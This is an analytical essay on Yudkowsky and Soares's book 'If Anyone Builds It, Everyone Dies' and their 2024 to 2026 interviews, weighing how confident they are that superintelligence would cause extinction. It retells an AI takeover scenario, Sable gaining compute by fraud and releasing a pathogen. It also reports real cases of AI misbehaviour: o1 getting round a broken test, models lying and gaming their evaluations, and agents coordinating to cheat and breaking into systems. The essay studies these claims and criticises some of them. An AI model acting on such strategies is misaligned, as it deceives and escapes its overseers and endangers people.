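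The chapter "Grown, Not Crafted" describes how engineers make these systems. According to MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 2*, modern AIs violate many assumptions that people make about handcrafted software. In an ordinary program, a programmer decides what each part should do. The makers of a language model start with billions of random numbers and a vast amount of text. For each number, the training procedure works out whether raising or lowering it slightly would have improved the model's guess at the next word, and nudges it that way. Engineers write this procedure, known as gradient descent, but nobody chooses the resulting numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare having those numbers to having a person's DNA, from which a geneticist might read eye color but not character. They also argue that humanlike speech does not prove that there is a humanlike mind behind it, and that a brain and a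 language model are different machines in the way that a sailboat and an airplane are.

A system made like this can still "want" things, in the sense that Stockfish wants to win at chess. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training for success produces wanting because wanting is a good way to get things done. One of its examples comes from a test of o1, a hacking exercise in which the model had to get a hidden piece of text, the "flag", from a server. The server wasn't running, by accident, and o1 found a way to start it so that it returned the flag directly. The book takes this as a sign that a model trained to solve hard problems also learns to get around obstacles in general, including ones its makers never thought of.

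In the exercise, o1 was pursuing a task that people had given it, so the exercise doesn't show that an AI would have aims of its own. To support that claim, the book returns to the argument about human evolution in *AGI Ruin* and adds the example of ice cream, which people invented to satisfy a taste for sugar and fat that had once helped their ancestors survive. The book predicts that an AI will similarly pick up drives that happened to score well in training, and will follow them once it can reshape its surroundings. It concludes that the AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The book thus puts *m*, the probability that a superintelligence built under present conditions is misaligned, very close to one, whereas MIRI's 2024 sentence for lawmakers had left *m* open.

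An AI with strange preferences would be harmless if it had no reason to get rid of humans, or no means. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeats the familiar arguments that humans use resources the AI could want and could build a rival to it, and adds that they might start a nuclear war.

Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", covers how an AI could defeat humanity. According to MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter answers, among other questions, how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it can pay people. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, gained about 250,000 followers and a cryptocurrency wallet nominally worth $51 million. On technologies that sound impossible, they point out that grass already copies itself and that trees build themselves largely out of air.

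These examples show that particular feats are possible, but they don't settle how an AI would fare against people who had noticed it and were fighting back. For that, the book relies on Yudkowsky's comparison with chess, in which a beginner can be sure of losing to Stockfish without knowing how.

Lastly, the book argues that the makers get only one real attempt. Engineers can test a space probe for years on the ground, but after launch it either works or it doesn't. The book also uses the Chernobyl accident to show that a nuclear reactor is hard to control because its processes are fast, its safety margins are narrow and small errors can compound. Its example from computer security is a system that withstands billions of inputs and then fails on the one an attacker searches for. The book adds that any clever scheme for getting a second attempt would itself have to work the first time. Reviewers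 disagree about whether the one-attempt premise needs a fast takeoff. The book concludes that nobody can meet the challenge "with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill", and that everyone would therefore die.

The condition about present methods matters to only some of these steps. A superintelligence would be physically possible, and power would be useful to it, however it was built. But if developers could deliberately choose an AI's aims, or reliably read them before switching it on, the steps about growing and training would no longer apply. They would still need to succeed the first time, but that would be much less frightening.

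### The story of Sable

Chapters 7 to 9 describe one way AI could cause human extinction. According to SuperSummary's guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model, in the near future. Many instances of Sable run in parallel, work together and reason in a language that no human can read. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, a LessWrong post by a first-time contributor, summarizes what follows. Sable gets computing power by fraud and theft, sets up biological laboratories and releases a slow-acting pathogen that only it can partially cure. Human institutions collapse and give Sable more and more computing power in the hope that it will treat the cancers caused by the pathogen. Sable uses this power to build robots to replace the human workforce, and eventually improves itself and consumes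 the Earth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in a blog post of the same name as the book that, in a draft he read, the scenario ends with self-replicating nanotechnology consuming the planet's surface within hours or days.

MIRI's *Resources for Part II* says that the story isn't a prediction. Each choice made in writing it may seem plausible, but a long series of plausible choices is improbable. If the plot depended on ten independent choices, each with a probability of 80 percent, the whole would have a probability of about 11 percent. The story is meant to show that the outcome can be easier to predict than the route. Several times Sable tries a number of methods at once, and the plot is the same whichever of them works. Things often go badly for Sable when they could plausibly have gone well. Sable also doesn't improve itself much until humans have lost control, which is meant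 to show, according to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, that the core argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

The story of Sable can show that at least one coherent path leads to extinction, but near-certainty requires that almost all paths do. In this story, the copies of Sable cooperate, no rival AI is close behind, and people don't mount a coordinated response in time. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a different story, with thousands of superhuman AIs around the world waiting for the right day to strike, and that the many possible futures "all lead to the same place" once such a story begins. They don't tell those other stories, and their confidence about how they end comes from the premises in the first six chapters. A reader who doubts those premises won't find independent support for them in the Sable story.

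### The hope that an AI would keep people alive

Chapter 5 is for readers who accept that a superintelligence would have strange aims but hope that it would let us live. According to MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5*, some hope that the AI would trade with us, that it would leave us alone because the universe is big, or that it would be intelligent enough to discover that helping us is right. Many of the replies rest on the claims that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little.

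The hope for trade has some basis in respectable economics. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay written before the book, gives an example with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labor to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, and each still has 30 of both. Both countries gain, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

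However, the calculation leaves out the option of taking over Sylvania, as MIRI had already objected in "The Problem". An AI also wouldn't pay much for human work if its own machines could do it for less. The same essay gives the example of trying to sell a very rich man a single cookie for $77. He might value the cookie at more than $77, but he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

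MIRI also argues, in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, that even an AI that wanted interesting minds around wouldn't need to keep humans as pets or curiosities, because it could build minds that interested it more. The size of the universe wouldn't protect us either, because an AI could use the Earth as well as everything else.

The chapter opens with a parable meant to counter the hope that an AI will discover morality and act on it. In the parable, birdlike aliens care about having the correct number of stones in a nest. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, a student's notes on the book (Dineen, 2026), mentions that the aliens are fond of prime numbers, so forty-one stones would be acceptable. A human can understand this preference without sharing it, and an AI could likewise understand human morality without wanting to act on it.

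The hope that an AI would care about us just a little is harder to dismiss, because there are still horses long after most people stopped needing them. The earlier post *But why would the AI kill us* replies that some people enjoy having horses around, and that an AI that felt the same about humans would spare us. But nobody knows how to make an AI feel that way, and finding out is a large part of the alignment problem.

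MIRI's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* supposes for the sake of argument that an AI has billions of minor preferences, one of them for free people getting what they want, and that it spends a billionth of the universe's resources on that one. It still predicts a bad result, because the AI's other preferences would distort this one. People who want to preserve nature might also want to remove its agonizing parasites, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might alter them in a similar way. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. Or it might count almost all living things equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

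Some of the futures the writers describe are horrible but still have people in them, so their argument supports the claim that a slightly caring AI would do us little good better than it supports the claim that everyone would die. They also call their conclusion here a "top guess", which is much less confident than "vanishingly unlikely". In a footnote, they allow that with enough understanding, people should eventually be able to build an AI motivated to do what we mean, but they call this a pipe dream if developers have to do it with AIs that are grown. Like the textbook from the future in *AGI Ruin*, the footnote leaves room for a more careful and much less deadly route to superintelligence.

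### The full thesis beside the TIME article

The full thesis, given in the book's introduction, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence using techniques and an understanding of AI even remotely like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The table compares the parts of this thesis with those of the "most likely result" sentence that Yudkowsky published in TIME in March 2023.

| | TIME, 2023 | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 |
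|---|---|---|
| Whose view | Yudkowsky's and that of many other researchers | The two authors' |
| Who builds it | Anyone | "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" |
| Condition | Circumstances at all like those in 2023 | "anything remotely like current techniques" and "the present understanding of AI" |
| Probability | "the most likely result" | No qualifying word |
| Outcome | The death of every human being | "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" |

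The book omits the qualifying words, so its claim is firmer than that sentence, but no firmer than the clarification Yudkowsky added two days after the article, which also said flatly that everyone will die. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't mean their claim as hyperbole, and call it "the most direct extrapolation" from today's knowledge, evidence and institutional conduct. They don't suggest that this extrapolation is likely to fail.

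The condition has changed more than the probability. "Circumstances" in the TIME sentence could include the race between companies and the lack of any government control. If the major powers shut down the companies and ran a single, unhurried project with the methods of 2025, one could argue that the TIME sentence no longer applied. The 2025 sentence would clearly still apply, since it covers any group that uses current techniques and understanding. But a reckless company with really new techniques and a much deeper understanding would fall outside the book's condition, even if it were racing its competitors just as companies did in 2023.

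"Current" also refers to a later date in the 2025 book than in the TIME article, so the claim covers reasoning models such as o1, which OpenAI hadn't released when the article came out. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently didn't think two and a half years of progress offered a way out of the danger. But they don't say how different a technique would have to be before it stopped being "remotely like" current ones, so it's hard to tell when the claim would stop applying.

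The 2025 book defines what must not be built more clearly than Yudkowsky did in 2023. His clarification that year was about "sufficiently powerful" AI, and a critic could complain that an AI only counts as sufficiently powerful if it can kill everyone. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence by its ability at mental tasks, so they have to argue that it could defeat humanity. Even their supporters don't always keep to this definition. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the "it" in the title is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. That definition makes *m* one automatically and most of the argument about training unnecessary. The book's thesis sentence doesn't include the word "misaligned", because Yudkowsky and Soares are claiming that a superintelligence built with today's methods would be misaligned as well as deadly.

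### Where the condition is missing

Neither the title nor the American subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (as given in Ethics Unwrapped's reading list), includes a condition about techniques or understanding. The British subtitle, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, contains no prediction. The publisher's description ends by repeating the title. Reviewers later objected that the title and the text make different claims.

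The omissions inside the book are more revealing than those on the cover, which has little room for qualifications. When the book argues for a worldwide ban, it says that if anyone anywhere builds superintelligence, "everyone everywhere dies". The remark about an AI's preferences being misaligned "no matter how it was trained" covers any kind of training, including kinds that nobody has invented. In the supplement, MIRI also states in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* that "we know that smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous", without mentioning how people would build it.

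Yudkowsky and Soares probably don't hold the unconditional claim. Their footnote about an AI that does what we mean contradicts it, and so does their hope that humanity might one day be in a better position. They seem to drop the condition when discussing the next few years, in which they don't expect anyone to meet it. Readers who know the book mainly by its title won't see this.

### Easy calls and hard calls

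In the introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", the authors admit to a good deal of uncertainty about the hard calls. They don't know whether humanity has ten years left, or how intelligent an AI has to be before it can start a chain of ever better AIs. They consider it an easy call that everyone would die if people built superintelligence "anytime soon".

MIRI's example of a hard call is the timing of nuclear weapons. When Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions, wrote to warn the United States about such weapons in 1939, MIRI points out, he couldn't have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Experts have been no better at predicting when AI will reach a given level of ability. In 2021, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. By 2022 they expected it in 2037, and by 2023 in 2033. Superforecasters, people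 who consistently win forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold medal standard at the International Math Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

According to a passage of the supplement quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, it is also hard to predict whether one AI will come to dominate or many will develop side by side. The details of the route to disaster are hard to predict too, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't want readers to treat the Sable scenario as a forecast.

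The record of wrong predictions about timing gives people a reason to act before they know when superintelligence will come, but it doesn't show that the effects of superintelligence are easy to foresee. Szilard could support his warning with the physics of chain reactions, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's "easy call" depends on a series of premises that they defend largely by analogy. If the conclusion needed five independent premises, each with a probability of 98 percent, its probability would be about 90 percent. They could reply that their premises aren't independent, and that an alignment effort has many more ways to fail than to succeed. But an "easy call" in their sense requires more than premises that are each very likely.

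In MIRI's *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the book's title expresses "complete certitude." They compare it to what someone might shout at a friend who is about to drink poison. The friend might conceivably survive, paralyzed from the neck down, if a brilliant doctor found an unprecedented cure. They also call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, and say that people will die "with very high probability" if the international community doesn't intervene. This wording rules out a probability of 100 percent but is consistent with 99 percent. The book gives no figure. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* attributes a probability of more than 90 percent to Yudkowsky and Soares, but notes that the figure comes from sources such as podcasts.

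In the survival scenario that Yudkowsky and Soares find most plausible, an AI still kills us, "but only mostly", as MIRI puts it, because it might keep records of the people who once lived. Its probes might later meet distant aliens with a superintelligence of their own, who might buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes. It would then be debatable whether everyone had died.

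### What was new in 2025

Little of the reasoning was new. A review in Lawfare places the book in a long line of works about catastrophic AI. *AGI Ruin* had already included the argument from evolution and the single critical attempt, and the authors' side had already responded online with the replies about horses and trade. The book is for people who had read none of this, and Aaronson called it by far the clearest and most accessible presentation of Yudkowsky's beliefs.

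Aaronson also thought the authors could now point to real examples for arguments that used to be abstract. Around 2008 he had considered Yudkowsky's worries comically premature. Since then AIs have lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked the criteria used to evaluate them, as Yudkowsky had warned they would. Such incidents make it easier to believe that training can produce behavior nobody asked for, and they are some direct evidence for a high *m*. They are much weaker evidence for *k*, the probability that a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone, because none of the systems involved was remotely capable of killing everyone.

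The book also gives this audience a full story, which Yudkowsky had no time for at TED in 2023, and its policy proposals are more detailed. It calls for international observers to monitor the computing power that could train more powerful AIs, a low limit on how many advanced chips anyone may own unmonitored, and a ban on publishing research into more powerful AI methods.

Yudkowsky was the sole author of the TIME article. In the 2025 book, Soares joined him in asserting the full thesis and in assuring readers that neither of them was exaggerating.

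## What Yudkowsky and Soares told interviewers and readers from 2024 to 2026

MIRI's documents don't establish what any one leader believes, because several people had to agree on the wording. Interviewers could question Yudkowsky and Soares individually and press them when an answer was vague.

Yudkowsky spoke to the Guardian in early 2024, around the time MIRI announced its change of strategy. Most of the other interviews date from autumn 2025, when the book came out. Both men spoke to Wired that September, and to Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2025), for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. Yudkowsky spoke several times with Kevin Roose for the New York Times profile that DT Next reprinted, and appeared on the newspaper's podcast, The Ezra Klein Show. Soares made his case to Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us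 all?* (2025) and to Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova in Risky Business' *Society is betting on AI*.

In September 2026 Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien marked the book's first anniversary with an essay, *One Year Closer*. The next month Soares was on a podcast with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic. Gioino (2026) reported what Soares said in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

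| Date | Speaker and outlet | Words or figure | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Yudkowsky, the Guardian | Humanity has "a shred of a chance" | Overall |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares, Wired | Both expect AI to kill them | Overall, within their lifetimes |
| September 12, 2025 | Soares, Albergotti | "Almost all of the ways it could go don't go well for us" | Conditional |
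| September 2025 | Yudkowsky, DT Next | 99.5 percent, at an earlier, undated meeting | Unclear |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky, DT Next | "Stop making up these numbers" | Declines to give a figure |
| Autumn 2025 | Yudkowsky, The Ezra Klein Show | "as afraid as you could possibly be" (the show's words) | No probability |
| October 16, 2025 | Soares, Clearer Thinking | "a death sentence" | Conditional on modern methods, present understanding and "anytime soon" |
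| October 16, 2025 | Soares, Clearer Thinking | Perhaps less than two years left, perhaps 12 | Timing only |
| Autumn 2025 | Soares, Risky Business | "so convinced of his argument" (the show's words) | No probability |
| September 16, 2026 | Both, Yudkowsky and Soares | "still being alive and fighting" | No probability |
| October 2026 | Soares, Gioino | "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" | Limited to ten years |
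| October 2026 | Soares, Gioino | "I don't think it's inevitable" | Overall |

Someone who gives different interviewers the same answer over several years probably isn't exaggerating for one occasion, and the conditions they add unprompted suggest which ones they take seriously. But readers can't tell from the answers how sure the person is in private, because anyone promoting a book or a ban has a reason to keep giving the same answer even if their confidence has changed.

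### Yudkowsky's expectations and his dislike of numbers

Yudkowsky's "shred of a chance" in the Guardian is an overall forecast, with no condition about methods and no date. It sounds slightly less bleak than the zeros in "Death with Dignity", but he hadn't meant those literally. A shred could be 0.1 percent or 3 percent, and either would leave P, the overall probability of extinction, above 95 percent. So at the start of 2024 he was apparently still near-certain of extinction, as well as of what superintelligence would do.

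Yudkowsky's answer to Wired in September 2025 is harder to convert into a probability, because expecting something is as vague here as it was in "The Problem". He was 46 that month. For his answer to be right, somebody has to build an AI that kills him before he dies of anything else, and governments have to fail to prevent it. He and Soares were therefore forecasting the next few decades, including what governments would do.

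By the time Roose published his profile, Yudkowsky no longer wanted to give any figures. Roose wrote that Yudkowsky had once predicted very precisely how long it would take to develop superhuman AI, but now balked at such exercises. Yudkowsky complained that people used to trade timelines like astrological signs and now traded probabilities of everybody dying. He said that if the probability is "quite large" and nobody knows when it's going to happen, people should deal with it.

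Part of the reason is practical. If a ban on superintelligence would do more good than harm at any risk above 10 percent, someone who puts the risk at 60 percent and someone who puts it at 99 percent should both support the ban, and they gain little by arguing over whose number is better. Yudkowsky also seems to doubt that people's numbers measure anything, since he compared them to star signs. That objection applies to his own 99.5 percent as well. Answering without a number also makes his views harder to follow. "Quite large" fits both 99.5 percent and 80 percent, so nobody could tell from this answer if he had moved from one to the other.

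Roose also asked Yudkowsky about mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of AI models, which might one day give people better ways to control them. Yudkowsky answered that nothing in the past 25 years had invalidated the underlying theories. He told Roose to imagine asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed their mind about "rocks falling off cliffs". He plainly hadn't lowered *c*, the probability of extinction if someone builds superintelligence under present conditions. The comparison conveys how sure he is better than it explains why, since physicists have seen many rocks fall but nobody has seen a superintelligence.

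He also thought it made no difference which company got there first, even though he called OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the rest of the field and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better. Someone who thought a careful company would kill everyone with a probability of 70 percent and a careless one with a probability of 95 percent would care a good deal about who was ahead. His indifference makes sense if *c* is close to one for every company.

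Any hope Yudkowsky had for P depended on governments. He told Roose that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". Roose also wrote that Yudkowsky's friends found him happier and less inclined to give up on humanity. He may have become slightly more hopeful about the forecast, but Roose mentions in the same passage that he had also found a partner and moved away from the Bay Area.

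In its notes, The Ezra Klein Show calls Yudkowsky "as afraid as you could possibly be" and asks what makes him so certain. Fear depends on what people stand to lose as well as how likely they are to lose it, so someone who put extinction at 40 percent could be just as afraid. Yudkowsky's remarks to Albergotti are more relevant to whether he was exaggerating. He said that humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist, and that at some point somebody has to say what is actually happening. He accepted that this might put some people off.

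### Soares's reasons in the autumn of 2025

Greenberg released his interview with Soares a month after the book came out, but Soares talks about the book as though it were not yet published. Greenberg first asked whether superhuman AI would kill us all if we built it. Soares replied that building it "anytime soon", with anything remotely like modern methods and the current understanding of AI, would be a death sentence. The book sets the same conditions, and Soares included them without being pressed.

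Soares later said that people often mishear him as claiming that the risk is tiny but still deserves a lot of attention. He and Yudkowsky had tried to rule out that reading with their book's title. Yet in explaining the title, he also said that an AI with alien drives would be "very likely" to transform the world in a way that left no room for humans. His wording varied within one conversation, as MIRI's does between documents.

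Greenberg asked why people shouldn't take hope from the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-5, since OpenAI's later models were so much better behaved. Soares replied with two theories about early humans. In one, they really care about reproducing. In the other, they care about different things that happen to lead to reproduction in their surroundings, and they will invent birth control once they can. Under both theories, cleverer humans will have more children in the ancestral environment, so seeing this happen doesn't show which theory is right. Similarly, he argued, an AI that cares about the right things and an AI with strange drives that overlap with the right things during training would both look helpful, so better behavior isn't evidence for either possibility.

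To tell the theories apart, Soares looked at cases in which AIs kept behaving badly despite their makers' efforts to stop them. When people ask chatbots whether to tell someone with symptoms of psychosis that they need sleep or that they are the chosen one, chatbots recommend sleep. But some have encouraged the delusion in actual conversations. Soares took this to show that a chatbot can know what its makers want and do something else.

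Soares explained in more detail why chatbots invent court cases when they draft legal briefs. The first stage of training rewards a language model for producing text close to what a real author would have written, and real briefs cite cases. A brief full of invented cases is much closer to a real one than "I don't know" is. Telling the model to act as a lawyer who admits ignorance doesn't help much, because that lawyer would never have written the brief without knowing the cases. Soares guessed that a tendency left over from this first stage was overriding the later training to follow instructions, though he admitted that nobody could look inside the model to check.

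Soares doubted that more training would remove such impulses. When Elon Musk wanted his company's chatbot, Grok, to be less "woke", retraining led it to call itself MechaHitler. Soares thought developers who retrain a tangled system usually get a different set of weird drives.

If stubborn misbehavior is evidence that AIs have strange drives, its absence should be evidence against them, though Soares didn't draw that conclusion. Suppose such misbehavior has a 90 percent chance of turning up if AIs have strange drives, and a 45 percent chance if they mostly share our aims. Seeing it doubles the odds in favor of strange drives. The chance of not seeing it is 10 percent on the first theory and 55 percent on the second, so if companies got rid of the misbehavior, the odds should fall to less than a fifth of what they had been. Soares said he was sure that companies would eventually get rid of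 the invented cases, but also that present tools could only shove such problems "under the rug". If he is right about the tools, good behavior is little evidence that an AI shares our aims, and only a way of reading its mind could reassure him. He did say that people could in principle come to understand an AI's mind and then build a better one.

Greenberg then asked how central AI self-improvement was to Soares's argument. "It's not central at all," Soares answered. He thought such a feedback loop was plausible, but less so if the AIs were giant messes that they couldn't understand any better than humans can. His argument also didn't require superintelligence to arrive on a particular day. He said that if AI learned to automate AI research, everything might be over within a month, or it might not. He worried about AI automating whatever lets humans make scientific discoveries and build a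 civilization, however quickly or slowly that happened.

This reply is important because critics of *AGI Ruin* had based much of their hope on gradual progress. But it leaves open how much a slow arrival would lower his *c*. A slow arrival would also give governments more time to stop the companies, which would lower *b*, the probability that anyone builds superintelligence under present conditions.

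He wouldn't commit to dates. He could tell a story in which humanity had less than two years left and another in which it had 12. He compared people who doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence to someone in 2016 who saw AlphaGo beat a Go champion and doubted that its methods would lead there. That person might have been right about AlphaGo, but language models arrived a couple of years later and could do far more. He argued that to be confident we have a long time, a person would have to know how intelligence works and why humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees didn't. This argument undermines confidence in a long wait but doesn't support confidence in a short one. He seemed to accept this, since he thought people should start preparing in either case.

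Greenberg asked Soares to suppose that superhuman AI arrives in five to twenty years and everything goes well, and to explain how that happened. Soares said that he would be very surprised, and that it mostly just shouldn't happen with current technology. His explanation was that somebody had come up with a whole new paradigm for AI, one that was much easier to understand. That world doesn't meet the condition about present methods and understanding, so even when Soares had to imagine survival, he didn't imagine an exception to the conditional claim. His answer is better evidence of a very high *c* than the phrase "death sentence", which anyone might use for effect.

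He told Albergotti that "almost all" the ways things could go would be bad for us. Taken strictly, this is a statement about the number of possible outcomes. It makes survival improbable only if the few good outcomes aren't much likelier than the others, and alignment researchers are trying to make them likelier. In the interview with Greenberg, he had at least argued that the researchers were failing. The description of the Risky Business episode adds only that he was convinced enough to call for a complete stop to AI development.

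### The book's first anniversary

By 2026 the subject was getting somewhat less attention. People had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties, according to the introduction to another interview with Soares, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*

*One Year Closer*, published on September 16, 2026, begins by offering 1,000 free e-books "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Yudkowsky and Soares noted that the book's admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress that January. Most of the changes they described from the past year involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become able to automate hours of programming. By March, they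 wrote, Anthropic had "stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability in a model called Mythos. Anthropic followed in April with Project Glasswing, which they described as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis.

These developments fit the book's prediction that AI would outgrow the shallowness of models like o1. The essay also describes swarms of agents "coordinating to cheat on tasks" and to acquire resources. A skeptical reader could have objected to how the copies of Sable cooperate in the book's story, but that objection is weaker if agents had already started cooperating.

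Everyone still being alive is very weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. Nobody had built a superintelligence, so their conditional claim was untested, and their forecast had barely been tested either. A pessimist who gives humanity an even chance of lasting ten years, with the risk spread evenly over them, would put the chance of surviving any one year at the tenth root of 0.5, or about 93 percent, and so would also have expected to be alive at the anniversary.

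Soares told Thompson that he drew some hope from that summer's incident in which AI agents broke into another company's systems, because it had shown parts of his argument to the public without, as far as anyone knows, causing lasting harm. The same event can make him surer that training produces unwanted behavior, which supports a high *c*, and more hopeful about P, because frightened people may demand a halt, so his hope shouldn't count as a retreat from the conditional claim.

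### "More than 50%" within a decade

In the same conversation, Thompson asked whether Soares thought there was more than a 50 percent chance that humans wouldn't be around in ten years. Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point." Thompson had introduced the 50 percent figure, and Soares didn't say how far above it his own estimate was.

Next to the 99.5 percent that Yudkowsky once gave Roose, this can look like a dramatic loss of confidence. The speakers are different, however, and so are the questions. Let *s* be the probability that somebody builds superintelligence under present conditions within ten years. If extinction would follow quickly, and other routes to it are unlikely enough to ignore, then

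probability of extinction within ten years = s·c

If the chance that superintelligence is built within the decade (*s*) is 55 percent, and the chance that it would kill everyone if built (*c*) is 95 percent, then the chance that it kills everyone within the decade is 0.55 × 0.95, or about 52 percent. A person can be nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone and still give humanity almost an even chance of surviving the decade, because superintelligence may take longer than that to build.

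If *c* is 99.5 percent instead of 95 percent, the chance of surviving superintelligence falls from one in twenty to one in two hundred, but the ten-year figure rises by less than three points, to about 55 percent. If *s* is 90 percent and *c* only 60 percent, the product is 54 percent. Someone who expected superintelligence very soon, and thought we had a 40 percent chance of surviving it, could therefore have given Thompson the same answer. Soares's exchange with Greenberg is better evidence about *c* than this figure, which is poor evidence by itself.

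The figure also grows if the period is longer. Suppose that in each decade there is a 55 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence, if nobody has built it before. With *c* at 95 percent, the probability of extinction is about 76 percent after twenty years and 86 percent after thirty, and it can never exceed 95 percent. For this model to give an overall forecast of 99.5 percent, *c* would have to be at least 99.5 percent, and either the period would have to be long or the companies would have to build superintelligence very quickly.

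In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't know whether humanity had ten years left. In the Greenberg interview, Soares could imagine two years or 12, and said that both stories were moot. By October 2026 he was willing to say that extinction within ten years was more likely than not, and his words "at this point" suggest that recent events had influenced him. Gioino also reports that Soares thought a real escaped AI would probably move faster than Sable does in the book, in "an intelligence explosion". A year earlier he had called self-improvement plausible but inessential. He had apparently become more definite about two of the book's hard calls, although he may just have been more willing to answer. He had stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years before, so short horizons weren't new to him.

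### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Soares compared his confidence to what he would feel about a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian grandmaster. He is sure Carlsen would win, but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate. Yudkowsky used Stockfish to make the same point, in reply to people who think that nobody can be confident about an event without being able to describe it.

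If Carlsen could win a game in twenty equally likely ways, a bet on any one of them would succeed about 5 percent of the time. A bet on Carlsen to win would succeed almost every time, because it covers all twenty. Similarly, Soares could tell Thompson that he expected a real escape to be quicker than the one in the book without becoming less sure of how it would end, because any change in his view concerned only one of the possible paths to that ending.

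How sure an amateur should be depends on the difference in strength. Chess players measure it with Elo ratings. A player whose rating is *D* points below the opponent's should score, on average,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. For a gap of 1,300 points, *E* is about 0.0006, or roughly one point in 1,800 games. For a gap of 200 points it is 0.24. A weaker player can therefore be almost certain of losing to a grandmaster, but not to somebody who is merely better. Soares's comparison assumes a gap of the first sort. Critics who expect AI to remain near the human level for several years would say that the early games, at least, will be against a much weaker opponent.

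The chess comparison also assumes that the other player wants to win. We know Carlsen does, but the comparison gives no evidence about *m*, the probability of misalignment, which depends on whether a superintelligence would have aims that conflict with ours. It does support a high *k*, the probability that a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone, because it suggests that we would lose the conflict even though we can't say how. Soares still needs his arguments about training to reach near-certainty about *c*.

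Humanity could still avoid extinction by not building the AI that MIRI expects to cause it. Soares told Thompson that he does everything he can to stop "this eventuality", which he doesn't think is inevitable. He referred to a 1948 essay by C. S. Lewis, which said that people should be playing tennis when the atomic bomb comes, rather than cowering under their desks. Soares wanted them to be lobbying their governments for nonproliferation treaties.

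## The policies they asked for and the choices they made

Policy demands and personal choices are evidence of what people believe. Someone who has become less afraid of AI, for example, might ask governments for less or start saving for old age. Demands and choices are also harder to change than the wording of a newsletter, but people with quite different beliefs can ask for the same policies.

### From a worldwide halt to eight chips

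In TIME in March 2023, Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum copied out his terms in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI, and to track every GPU sold. He also wanted them to cap the computing power anyone may use for training, though he gave no number, and to lower the cap as algorithms improve. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. The only exception he considered was for AIs that work on biology and never start talking or planning, and he would have dropped it if it complicated matters.

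MIRI's 2024 communications strategy kept a worldwide shutdown as the objective, and MIRI called the off switch a "less dramatic request" to make in the meantime.

In May 2025, MIRI's technical governance team put the smaller request first, writing in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that its "main ask" was for humanity to preserve the option to halt. The team rated the risk of losing control of AI as low if countries built an off switch and then used it, medium if rival powers held one another back by threatening sabotage, and high if the United States raced ahead with a national project or left the companies alone. The team still wanted a halt, perhaps one lasting decades, but saw too little consensus or political will for it. Its immediate request to governments was smaller than Yudkowsky's in TIME, though its final aim was the same. The team was speaking for itself and not for MIRI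 as a whole.

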